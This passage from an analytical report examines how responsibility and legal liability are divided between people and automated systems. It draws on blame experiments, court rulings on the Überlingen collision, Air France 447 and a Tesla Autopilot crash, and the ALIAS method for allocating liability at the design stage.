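Calculated, measured and felt responsibility rose and fell together across the six groups, with a correlation of 0.98 between calculated and measured responsibility and 0.94 between measured and felt. But these are correlations between six averages, and they can be high despite a large error. Students with low accuracy should have left nearly everything to the accurate system, but they intervened far more than that.

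In the first experiment, these students' interventions made the results worse than if they had followed the light every time. Their responsibility score was higher than a rational person's would have been because they overrode good advice. Overriding good advice is a milder form of the random disobedience in the objection, and it appeared in both experiments.

The students' ratings depended mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. The three questions behind the "felt" column were about how much they had used and relied on the system, so the column reflects a sense of contribution more than a sense of guilt or duty. A separate question was whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible". In the first experiment, students with low accuracy rated this 4.3 out of 7 for the accurate system, although the calculated share was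 only 12%. People can apparently think someone contributed little and still hold them responsible.

Most of the students were young engineers, the task was simple, and the only penalty for a mistake was losing points, so the experiments are weak evidence about how a nurse or pilot feels after a real accident.

### Whom people blame when both make a mistake

Investigators, managers and jurors bring their own intuitions to a case. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and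 the second driver did nothing, so both made a mistake.

When only one driver made a mistake, people put most of the blame on that driver, with no significant difference between the human and the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine. The gap was about 17 points on a scale up to 100 in the first study and at least 13 in the second.

The gap arose because people blamed the machine less when a human was involved. The machine's blame rating was 75.6 when it was the only driver, 59.5 when it made the same mistake with a human monitoring it, and 48.5 when it was monitoring a human driver. Respondents rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. The machine also got less blame as the monitor than as the driver, so the results do not support a simple rule of blaming whoever acts last.

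The two drivers in these stories are equally responsible by one formal measure of causation. Douer and Meyer describe a model by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that gives a party a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of other things that would have to change before that party's action made the difference. Either driver's action alone could have saved the pedestrian, so *N* is 0 and both drivers score 1.

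The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. It shrank to a few points when the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and it was about 3 points when the story in which both were at fault was later rerun with 2,000 people. Respondents gave similar answers about blame and causation, so we cannot tell from the study which of the two they had in mind.

Awad and colleagues fear that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly, so they suggest national safety rules instead. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, repeats the point in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. But reading a short story is different from hearing weeks of evidence, and the Florida jury in the Autopilot case held Tesla partly liable.

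*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) only partly supports this. It also found that people blame whichever party broke a norm, human or machine. But when people blamed one party more, they blamed the other less, and this worked the same way in both directions. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as acting autonomously to the same moral standards as humans. This may explain the difference from the earlier result, because a car with a human driver or monitor may seem less autonomous.

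Other studies also suggest that a person's formal role attracts blame. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, respondents held a supervisor more responsible for a supervised AI system than for a fully autonomous one. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, as Elish's argument would predict. But the pattern does not always hold. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people judged an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious crash, and another in which they judged the automation more harshly.

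An investigator can check for this bias by asking how serious the machine's mistake would seem if nobody had been in the car. If it would seem much more serious, the investigator may be overlooking a design fault because a person was there.

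## What courts decided after accidents in shared control

Courts are sometimes less ready than the public to blame the human. In three major cases, two air accidents and a car crash, they put part or all of the liability on companies and managers rather than on the person at the controls. The courts were answering different questions, since a criminal court decides whether a defendant committed an offence and a civil court decides who must pay.

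### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the freighter had two pilots aboard. Both aircraft had TCAS, and a controller in Zurich who worked for the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide was handling both. The German accident investigation agency, BFU, reconstructed what followed in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

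| Seconds before collision | Instruction | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory | Crew has been discussing the other aircraft for over a minute | Crew hears "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts to tell the Tupolev to descend quickly | Instructor tells the pilot to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | Pilot pushes the nose down | Pilot disconnects the autopilot 2 seconds later and descends |
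| 33 | | Copilot points out the climb instruction, and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 30 | | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | Crew acknowledges it | |
| 27 | | Pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster | | Descent steepens |
| 13 | | | Crew reports the RA to Zurich |
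| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster | Descent continues | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew had enough time. An aircraft in level flight that starts to climb 5 seconds after an RA gains about 740 feet in 36 seconds, by the formula used earlier. The crew's difficulty was that the controller's first message lasted almost eight seconds, so the RA arrived just as he was finishing it and the pilot was starting to descend. When the controller repeated his order, neither crew had told him about an RA. He also described the other aircraft as ahead and to the right, although the Boeing was on the left.

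The Boeing's crew promptly followed their resolution advisory (RA) and still collided, because the other crew was doing the opposite of what their own RA instructed. TCAS can reverse its instructions in such a case, but the version on these aircraft did so only if they were at least 100 feet apart in height, and the two were descending at nearly the same height.

BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew descended against its TCAS resolution advisory (RA). An underlying cause was that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. BFU also found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under today's rule, an RA takes precedence over a controller's instruction, so the crew would have known which to follow.

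### The managers' trial

The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost family members in the collision killed him in February 2004. According to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. On 4 September 2007, a district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them. Three managers received one-year prison sentences, suspended for two years, and a maintenance project leader received a suspended fine.

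The court acquitted the other four, including the controller on his break. One reason was that working alone in light traffic was common practice at the time. The court excused the employee who followed this practice but not the managers who allowed it, which is consistent because only the managers could change it. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), a presentation by two EUROCONTROL staff, reports that the judges found no intent to commit a crime but held that those convicted had failed to correct known safety deficiencies when they had the chance.

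Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that he had not known about the conditions and was not directly responsible for them. This reasoning can reward senior managers for not finding out about such conditions. Nobody appealed, so no higher court considered the point. The trial also did not settle whether a court would have convicted the controller.

### Three Spanish rulings on the TCAS makers

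Relatives of 30 victims first sued Honeywell and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), the American makers of the TCAS units, in the United States. A federal judge in New Jersey found that the case had too little connection with the state and sent the relatives to the Spanish courts. An international convention required those courts to apply the law of each company's home state, which was New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS.

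The relatives alleged a design defect because the makers had not installed improved software that would have reversed the Boeing's resolution advisory (RA). They also alleged a manufacturing defect, because the units had failed to reverse the RA even though the conditions in their own specification were met, and a warning defect, because the pilot's manual did not make clear that an RA overrides a controller's instructions. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), the judgment of Spain's Supreme Court that closed the case, describes how three courts ruled on these claims.

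| Ruling | Design | Manufacture | Manual | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona trial court, 2010 | Defect not proven | Defect not proven | Defective | Air traffic control 60%, crew 20%, makers 20% |
| Barcelona appeal court, 2012 | Defective | Defective | Defective | The makers alone |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | Makers cleared | Defective | Defective | The makers and air traffic control |

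The makers' share went from 20% to 100%, and the Supreme Court later put it at 50% for ACSS, though the evidence about the collision was largely the same throughout. Anyone predicting liability from the facts of an accident should expect this much uncertainty.

### Why the design passed and the manual did not

Engineers had proposed a better reversal rule in 2000, two years before the collision. The appeal court treated the lack of this rule as a design defect. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the FAA prescribed the software's logic and a maker could not sell a unit that departed from it. The FAA did not approve a revised version of the rule until April 2009. Units from different makers also have to coordinate in flight, so one maker could not safely have changed the logic alone.

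The makers escaped liability for the design because binding rules dictated it. Meeting a minimum safety standard was not enough for this defence, and the court also rejected the argument that no better design had been technically possible.

The trial court found that neither aircraft's flight manual gave a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) absolute priority over a controller. It traced this to the TCAS makers' own manual, on which the airlines had based their instructions and training. The makers replied that their readers were professionals. The Supreme Court held that a manual must still cover foreseeable mistakes by others, including a controller who contradicts an RA. The need for clarity was even greater because TCAS had only recently become compulsory in Europe and was not required in Russia.

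The makers also objected that nobody had shown how different wording would have prevented the collision. The Tribunal Supremo replied that, in general experience, adequate warnings prevent the harm they warn about, and that requiring them would otherwise be pointless. This is workable as a legal rule, since the crew could not testify, but it is too optimistic about pilots. In 2011, nine years after Überlingen, a Hahn Air crew also descended against a resolution advisory to climb.

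### A disputed manufacturing defect

The finding of a manufacturing defect is less secure. The appeal court held that the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart at some moments, and that TCAS should therefore have reversed the Boeing's resolution advisory. The court inferred that the TCAS units were processing altitude too slowly, partly because they had recorded the same altitude for four seconds at a time.

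The makers replied that the units recorded altitude in steps of 128 feet, so the recorded altitude could stay the same for several seconds while an aircraft descended. At 1,200 feet per minute, descending 128 feet takes 6.4 seconds, and four identical readings would be normal. At 2,000 feet per minute, it takes 3.8 seconds. The Supreme Court noted that the aircraft had at times descended much faster than 1,200 feet per minute, but it did not settle the technical question. The trial judge had thought a difference of more than 100 feet was possible, or even probable, but not proven. The Supreme Court can overturn a finding of fact only if it is plainly wrong or arbitrary.

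The makers of TCAS argued that it had not created the danger, and that a device that fails to prevent an accident is merely useless. The Supreme Court compared TCAS to airbags, seat belts and fire-protection systems, which are meant to limit harm that starts elsewhere. If such a product fails because of a defect, the maker is liable for the harm it should have prevented. By the same logic, the maker of any system that gives advice could be liable if a defect prevents an alert.

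### The crew's share, and the money

BFU had listed the crew's descent among the immediate causes, but the Spanish courts ultimately did not blame the crew. The appeal court adopted reasoning from the Swiss criminal case. The controller had sounded confident and well informed, and had given his order before the RA. When he mentioned traffic on the right, the crew could reasonably have thought he meant another aircraft that their display did not show. The unclear manual was a further reason not to blame them.

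A court had already ordered the Russian airline to compensate passengers' families. The Supreme Court did not treat that order as evidence against the crew, because an airline must pay for passengers' deaths up to a certain limit whether or not anyone was at fault.

Skyguide's communication systems were not working properly, too few people were on duty, and the one controller had to watch several screens. The Supreme Court held that these failings and the TCAS defects were about equally serious, because either safeguard would have prevented the collision if it had worked. It therefore put the makers' share at 50%.

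Only ACSS benefited from this. Arizona law makes each party pay for its own share of the fault, and lets a court assign a share to someone who is not a defendant if the defendant gives notice before the trial, which ACSS did by naming Skyguide in its reply to the claim. New Jersey law divides fault only among the parties to the case, so Honeywell could not pass any of it to Skyguide, which was not a party.

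For most victims, the appeal court had set the damages at $3 million, half from each maker. The Supreme Court's ruling changed a typical claim as follows:

| | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| ACSS | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Total from the makers | $3 million | $2.25 million |

Many families settled with Honeywell during the appeal, which left only their claims against ACSS. The trial court had awarded about $10.5 million, as Starrantino and Finocchiaro report. The individual awards added up to about $66 million in 2012 and about $42 million after the Supreme Court's ruling, before interest. Honeywell and ACSS sold the same product with the same defects but owed different amounts because they were based in different states.

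### Air France 447: a takeover without an explanation

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals partly blocked its three Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Once the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots at the controls had to fly by hand at once, while the captain was resting. The French investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed:

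| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A copilot takes control and soon raises the nose |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board |

In a stall, the nose is too high for the wings to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower it. This crew never made a sustained attempt to do so. The stall warning became misleading because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected the data, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

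This takeover was especially hard because the pilots had control immediately, without the 10 seconds that Regulation 157 normally allows a driver, and no message identified the failure. But the aircraft was flying normally at that moment, and keeping the existing pitch and engine power would have kept it safe. The crew had time to do this but did not understand the situation, and the courts had to decide who was responsible for that lack of understanding.

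### What Airbus and Air France knew

According to *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* (2026), an article on the aviation safety blog Fear of Landing, Airbus had warned in the mid-1990s that ice crystals in tropical storms could exceed the conditions for which the probes were certified. By late 1996, a more resistant Goodrich probe had passed certification, and Airbus offered it as an option.

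The aircraft that crashed had an older probe made by Thales. The BEA later found 36 documented cases of serious airspeed problems that Airbus attributed to ice, 27 with this probe and two with the Goodrich one. Comparing the probes properly would require the number of flights with each. Even so, ten airlines had told Airbus of such incidents between 2005 and 2009.

Air France recorded nine incidents in the ten months to March 2009, and the stall warning sounded in seven of them. The airline asked Airbus whether a newer Thales probe would help. Airbus correctly answered that it would do little against ice crystals at high altitude, but did not mention the Goodrich alternative. Air France began fitting the newer Thales probes anyway in the week before the crash, and planned to fit them to this aircraft when it reached Paris. The airline had not trained the crew to fly by hand at high altitude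 or to handle unreliable airspeed in the cruise.

### From acquittal to conviction

In 2019 investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, but it later went to trial. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found some acts of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined them €225,000 each, the maximum, according to its summary of the judgment (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

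The two courts differed mainly on causation. One of the faults that the appeal court attributed to Airbus in *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) concerns the cockpit display. The court found that a general message explaining the failure within its first seconds would have allowed the crew to react properly, and that Airbus should have introduced one after the first incidents that affected three probes. It classed this omission as negligence in informing airlines and pilots, and held that it contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths.

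In France, a company can be convicted if its ordinary negligence indirectly causes a death, whereas an individual must have committed a more serious fault. Once the appeal court accepted the causal link, it therefore did not have to find that Airbus had been reckless.

It is harder to judge whether the link is certain, because it depends on a prediction that a surprised crew would have read the message, understood it and flown differently. The Spanish court made a similar assumption about the TCAS manual. The assumption is better supported here, because the crew's main problem was not knowing what had failed. But they also did not respond to a stall warning that sounded for almost a minute, which suggests that one more message might not have been enough.

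The ruling on Air France centred on training. The pilots' union SNPL reports in *Crash du vol AF447* that the court recognised failings over the probe risk, the sharing of safety information, and crews' information and training on high-altitude stalls. The union had joined the proceedings to defend the pilots and welcomed the ruling.

The appeal court found Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). This goes further than saying that the pilots' mistakes did not excuse the companies. The French investigators had listed the crew's incorrect reactions and poor communication among the causes. Those reactions still contributed to the crash, but the ruling made the companies legally responsible for them.

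### The appeal and the case against prosecution

Both companies announced that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews how the lower court applied the law but does not rehear the evidence. Airbus (2026) argues that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the 2023 acquittal. Air France pointed out that its criminal liability had been ruled out twice, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Earlier decisions in a defendant's favour do not alone show a legal error, so the appeals will probably depend on how the lower court reasoned about negligence and causation. The convictions are not final until the appeals are decided.

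Fear of Landing accepts that the companies were negligent but objects to convicting them of manslaughter. Accident investigations depend on companies sharing unflattering information, and companies may share less if prosecutors can use it against them. Regulators banned the old probe and airlines improved their training without needing a verdict.

The concern about cooperation is reasonable, but the second point is weaker because those improvements came after 228 people had died, and the court criticized the companies for not acting earlier when they had reason to. A fine of €225,000 is negligible for either company, so any deterrence would have to come from damaged reputations or lost contracts. French law also allows courts to exclude a convicted company from public contracts for up to five years, but the court did not impose this.

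### Benavides v. Tesla: a driver who was partly in control

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver had to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

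At that speed, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 64 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.3 seconds, so McGee had to look up and brake fully at least 2.3 seconds before the impact to stop in time. A driver searching the floor for a phone can easily miss that moment.

McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking while Autopilot continued to steer. A distracted driver could misjudge this division of control. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

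McGee settled with the victims before the trial, which left Tesla as the only defendant. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the car had a design defect and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Florida, like Arizona, lets a jury assign fault to someone who is not a defendant, and Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation:

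| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the victims | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $242.6 million |

The percentages of fault are therefore a poor guide to how much Tesla owes. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, but Tesla owes almost twice the full amount of compensation. More than four-fifths of what it owes is punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

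### The arguments over the verdict

Tesla blames the driver alone. He was speeding, overriding the system with the accelerator and not looking at the road, and Tesla argues that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argues that manufacturers should not have to insure the public against reckless drivers, and that the jury should not have heard some of the evidence, including public statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk.

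The victims' lawyers reply that Tesla designed Autopilot for motorways with controlled access but let drivers use it elsewhere. They say Tesla monitored drivers too weakly, and that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's claims encouraged people to trust the system too much. On this view, McGee's inattention was a foreseeable result of Tesla's decisions. That does not excuse him, and the jury also held him responsible.

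The sides also disagree about how to apply their pretrial agreement to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla says the limit is three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to about $170 million. The victims' lawyers base the limit on the whole $129 million, which puts the $200 million in punitive damages well below it.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict. Her ruling means that a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, though another jury might not have. The strongest argument for Tesla is that a driver who overrides the braking by pressing the accelerator has taken back part of the task. The strongest argument against that is that Tesla could have prevented the use of Autopilot on that road, whether or not the driver pressed the accelerator. An appeal court could still disagree about the law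 or the damages.

### What moved liability away from the person acting

Four considerations recur in these cases:

| | Überlingen | Air France 447 | Benavides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weakness | Managers tolerated a lone controller at night | Both companies knew of repeated probe failures | The victims argued that Tesla knew drivers used Autopilot on unsuitable roads |
| Poor instructions | The TCAS manual was unclear about conflicting orders | No message explained the failure | The jury found the warnings inadequate |
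| Missing training | Not a ground for liability | Air France had not prepared its crews | Not an issue |
| Misleading claims | Not an issue | Not an issue | The victims relied on the name "Autopilot" and on Musk's statements |

Courts gave a known weakness the most weight when the company or manager could have corrected it. The Skyguide managers could have put a second controller on duty, and Air France could have trained its pilots. The TCAS makers were not liable for the reversal logic because they could not change it without the FAA's approval. The check on function allocation described earlier similarly requires that whoever is responsible for a result be able to act.

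A maker can correct instructions more easily than hardware or certified software, so poor instructions are harder to defend. Instructions also determine what the crew can reasonably know. An unclear manual therefore adds to the maker's fault and reduces the crew's, which can shift liability from the crew to the maker.

Responsibility for training usually falls on the employer instead. A private driver has no employer to provide training, and the manufacturer's statements about the car may be the only preparation the driver gets. Advertising and a product's name can therefore matter in a case about a car. They would hardly matter in one about an airliner, because professional pilots are expected to rely on the manual.

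These four cases are too few to show that courts generally favour the person at the controls. In both aviation cases the people who had acted were dead, so no court had to decide whether to convict them. The two drivers survived and fared worse. The Florida jury gave McGee most of the fault, and the Tempe prosecution went ahead only against Uber's operator. The drivers had also behaved very differently from the professionals in the aviation cases. Both drivers had stopped watching the road, while the Tupolev's crew was trying to follow instructions.

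### Minab: too little evidence to assign responsibility

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab in 2026 and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude, and The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. That does little to settle who was responsible, because responsibility depends on what the system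 proposed, what the person who approved the strike could see, how long they had and whether they could refuse. These details are not public, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

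## Settling liability before the system is used

The Spanish lawsuit over Überlingen ended more than twelve years after the collision, and the TCAS makers' share of the liability changed twice before then. A company about to install an automated system can't predict such shares exactly, but it can work out who would be liable for which failures and change the design or the contracts while that is still cheap.

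A European research project, ALIAS (Addressing the Liability Impact of Automated Systems), developed a procedure for settling liability before a system is used between 2011 and 2016. Lawyers at the European University Institute in Florence and human-factors specialists at the Rome company Deep Blue named it the Legal Case. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* lists "design according to liability" among its principles. This means that a team should look for legal problems at the design stage, when it can still redesign the system, reallocate liability or buy insurance.

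### The Legal Case in four steps

A lawyer who knows aviation leads the work, together with engineers and human-factors specialists. Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2013), in *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM*, describe the steps (ATM is air traffic management):

1. Describe the system. The team rates the level of automation separately for acquisition, analysis, choice and execution, using Save and Feuerberg's taxonomy. It writes down what each user, manager and developer is responsible for, then lists the possible failures.
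2. Find the liabilities. For each failure, the team notes who could be liable and on what legal ground, then works through the arguments on both sides.
3. Change the allocation. The team proposes changes to the design, the contracts or the insurance.
4. Report the results. If the parties accept them, they write them into their contracts. If not, they try another legal arrangement or another division of tasks.

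The list of failures separates active errors from latent conditions. An active error leads directly to the accident, such as a wrong instruction or a component that breaks. A latent condition, such as poor maintenance or a badly planned roster, can go unnoticed for years before it contributes to an accident.

Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2012) explain in *Liabilities and automation in aviation* that individuals are generally liable only for their own fault, but they can face criminal charges. Organisations can also be liable without any fault of their own. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's negligence. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm caused by what it made or did, however careful it was.

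### One pass through the method

A tool might predict conflicts between aircraft and propose a route change, which the controller then has to issue by radio. If the maker sets the filters and alert thresholds and the controller can't see them, acquisition is A5 and analysis is B5. The choice is C2 because the controller may think of a different solution, and execution is D1 because the only aid is an ordinary radio.

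The system's maker is responsible for the prediction and the manual. The controller's employer, an air navigation service provider, is responsible for the radar data, staffing and training. The controller accepts or replaces the proposal and issues the instruction, and the crew flies it.

The team also needs to know how long the controller has to decide. Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other at the same height, each at 450 knots. Five minutes before they would meet, the tool proposes a 20-degree turn for one of them. The turn has to take effect at least 1.9 minutes before they would meet to keep them 5 nautical miles apart. If the radio call and the start of the turn take half a minute, the controller has about 2.6 minutes to decide.

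Suppose TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA) and a passenger breaks a leg during the manoeuvre. The table compares three possible causes.

| | Late controller | Wrong advice | Unclear manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The advice is right, but the controller issues it after four minutes | A software error makes the tool propose a turn towards a third aircraft | The tool ignores aircraft that have left their planned route, and the manual doesn't mention it |
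| Kind of failure | Human active error | Technical active error | Latent condition |
| Controller | Negligent if a careful controller would have been quicker | Negligent only if the danger was plain on the screen | Probably not liable |
| Employer | Liable for the controller's negligence, and for its own if it left the room understaffed | Liable if it supplied wrong data or settings | Liable if it knew of the limit and left it out of the training |
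| Maker | Liable for a design defect if the alert was easy to miss | Liable for a design defect | Liable for a warning defect |

The passenger would usually claim from the airline first. *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management* (Contissa, 2011) summarises the Montreal Convention, under which the airline pays for an injury up to a set limit whether or not it was at fault. Since December 2024 the limit has been 151,880 special drawing rights, an international unit of account, or roughly US$200,000. The airline can avoid liability for any amount above the limit by proving that it was not negligent. It can then try to recover what it paid from whoever caused the accident, so the table still determines who ultimately bears the cost.

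In the first case, four minutes is well over the budget, but the team should still find out what else the controller was doing. If two other conflicts needed attention at the same moment, the problem is staffing. The remedy might be to send a second alert to a colleague if nobody has responded after a minute.

Contissa and colleagues map the sequence of legal arguments that could follow wrong advice from the system. The passenger argues that the design was unreasonably dangerous, and the maker replies that it matched the state of the art. They point out that the buyer can block this reply in advance with a contract that makes the maker strictly liable for software defects. Compliance with a technical standard isn't enough by itself to clear the maker. The design remedy is an independent check of each proposed turn against all known traffic.

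Of the three, the manual costs the least to correct, but the maker should also show the limitation on the screen. Accurate information can be defective if its presentation misleads. Contissa describes an American case, *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, in which the court treated an approach chart for Las Vegas as a defective product. The chart's numbers were correct, but its graphics conflicted with them and departed from the publisher's usual style.

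### Who has a reason to pay for the remedy

Contissa and colleagues define legal risk as the probability and severity of an unwanted legal outcome. Their maps provide the grounds for liability but no probabilities, which they hoped to take later from engineers' fault trees. A rough calculation is still useful. Here each accident costs €20 million, and all the figures are illustrative:

| Cause | Chance per year | Expected cost per year | Employer's part | Maker's part |
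|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late controller | 1 in 1,000 | €20,000 | €18,000 | €2,000 |
| Wrong advice | 1 in 4,000 | €5,000 | €1,000 | €4,000 |
| Unclear manual | 1 in 2,000 | €10,000 | €3,000 | €7,000 |

Suppose the second alert costs €6,000 a year and halves the number of accidents from late responses, which saves €10,000. The alert is worth having, but the maker, who would have to build it, gets only €1,000 of the saving. The maker therefore has no financial reason to build it unless the employer pays, and the purchase contract is the place to agree on that payment.

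The liability shares are the least reliable part of the calculation, as the changing rulings on the TCAS makers show. A team should run the calculation with several splits and prefer remedies that save more than they cost under all of them.

### What contracts and insurance can do

The parties can divide the cost among themselves almost as they like. The maker might accept liability for software defects, and the employer might cover claims from uses that the manual forbids. Insurance can cover a party's own losses or its duty to compensate others. An employer can also promise to pay any damages awarded against its controllers, but a controller sentenced to prison must still serve the sentence.

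A contract between the maker and the employer doesn't bind the passenger, who never signed it. As Contissa notes, software licences usually limit the developer's liability, but these limits don't apply to third parties.

The people who sign an agreement about liability must also have the authority to make it. Swiss controllers handled the airspace over Überlingen, in Germany, every day under letters of agreement that covered only technical arrangements and did not settle who was legally responsible. Contissa and colleagues report that in 2006 a court in Konstanz held that these letters had not validly transferred the task to Switzerland, and that Germany was therefore liable to the Russian airline for the controllers' mistakes. Germany appealed.

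The evidence for the Legal Case comes from its developers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ALIAS II* (2016) describes trials with expert groups on ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, and on remotely piloted aircraft. The experts found the process generally easy to follow and the proposed measures useful. These findings are a good reason to try the method, but they don't show that it predicts what courts decide.

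### How liability moves as execution is automated

Contissa observed in 2011 that liability in air traffic management fell mainly on controllers and pilots, and asked how far automation would shift it to makers and organisations. The route-change tool gives some idea of the answer, because a later version might send the instruction to the aircraft by data link.

| Execution | What could count as the controller's fault | Where liability tends to go |
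|---|---|---|
| D1: the controller speaks the instruction | A late or wrong instruction | The employer, for the controller's negligence |
| D3: the tool sends it when the controller clicks | Approving it without checking | The employer, and the maker if the advice was wrong |
| D6: the tool sends it unless the controller stops it | Failing to stop an obviously wrong message | Mostly the maker, and the employer if it made monitoring impractical |
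| D8: the controller can't stop it | Nothing during the sequence | The maker and the employer |

The shift occurs because negligence means carelessness, and a controller who does less has fewer chances to be careless. More of the outcome then depends on the product and on the organisation that chose it.

Settling liability in advance often fails in criminal law, which mostly punishes individuals. In 2001, a business jet taxied onto a runway in fog at Milan's Linate airport, and 118 people died. An Italian court sentenced the controller to eight years in prison, although the airport had no working ground radar. An appeal court cleared the airport director but not the controller. Contissa and colleagues also think managers may escape liability when a bad practice grows out of shared habits and no individual is in charge of it.

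A person who supervises an automated system can also remain liable. In one hypothetical case, a remotely piloted cargo aircraft loses its command link and flies on automatically, so the controller moves other traffic out of the way. The aircraft lands correctly but runs off the runway into a building. The controller is not liable, because clearing the area was a sensible precaution. Had the controller not done so, they could have been negligent for trusting the technology too much, even though they had no way to influence the aircraft. If nobody can find a defect, the company operating the aircraft probably pays, not the maker.

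When the link breaks in this example, an aircraft certified as remotely piloted also becomes, in effect, autonomous in mid-flight. The team would miss this change if it rated the level of automation in the Legal Case only for normal operation, so it should rate each failure mode as well.

A person who rejects a system's advice may be worse off than one who follows it. In *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, describes a case in which a controller rejects optional advice as inaccurate and two aircraft then come too close to each other. It expects that the controller would "most certainly" bear the liability. If controllers believe this, they will follow advice they doubt, and they will no longer catch the errors that their employer kept them in the task to catch. The employer can help by adopting a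 written rule against disciplining controllers who reject advice for reasons that were sensible at the time, but the rule can't bind a prosecutor.

IFATCA's policy is that a controller's responsibility should fall in proportion to the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. Considering the ability to intervene is sound, but the level of automation is hard to apply proportionally because the levels are labels rather than quantities. D6, for example, isn't twice as much automation as D3.

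### The new Product Liability Directive

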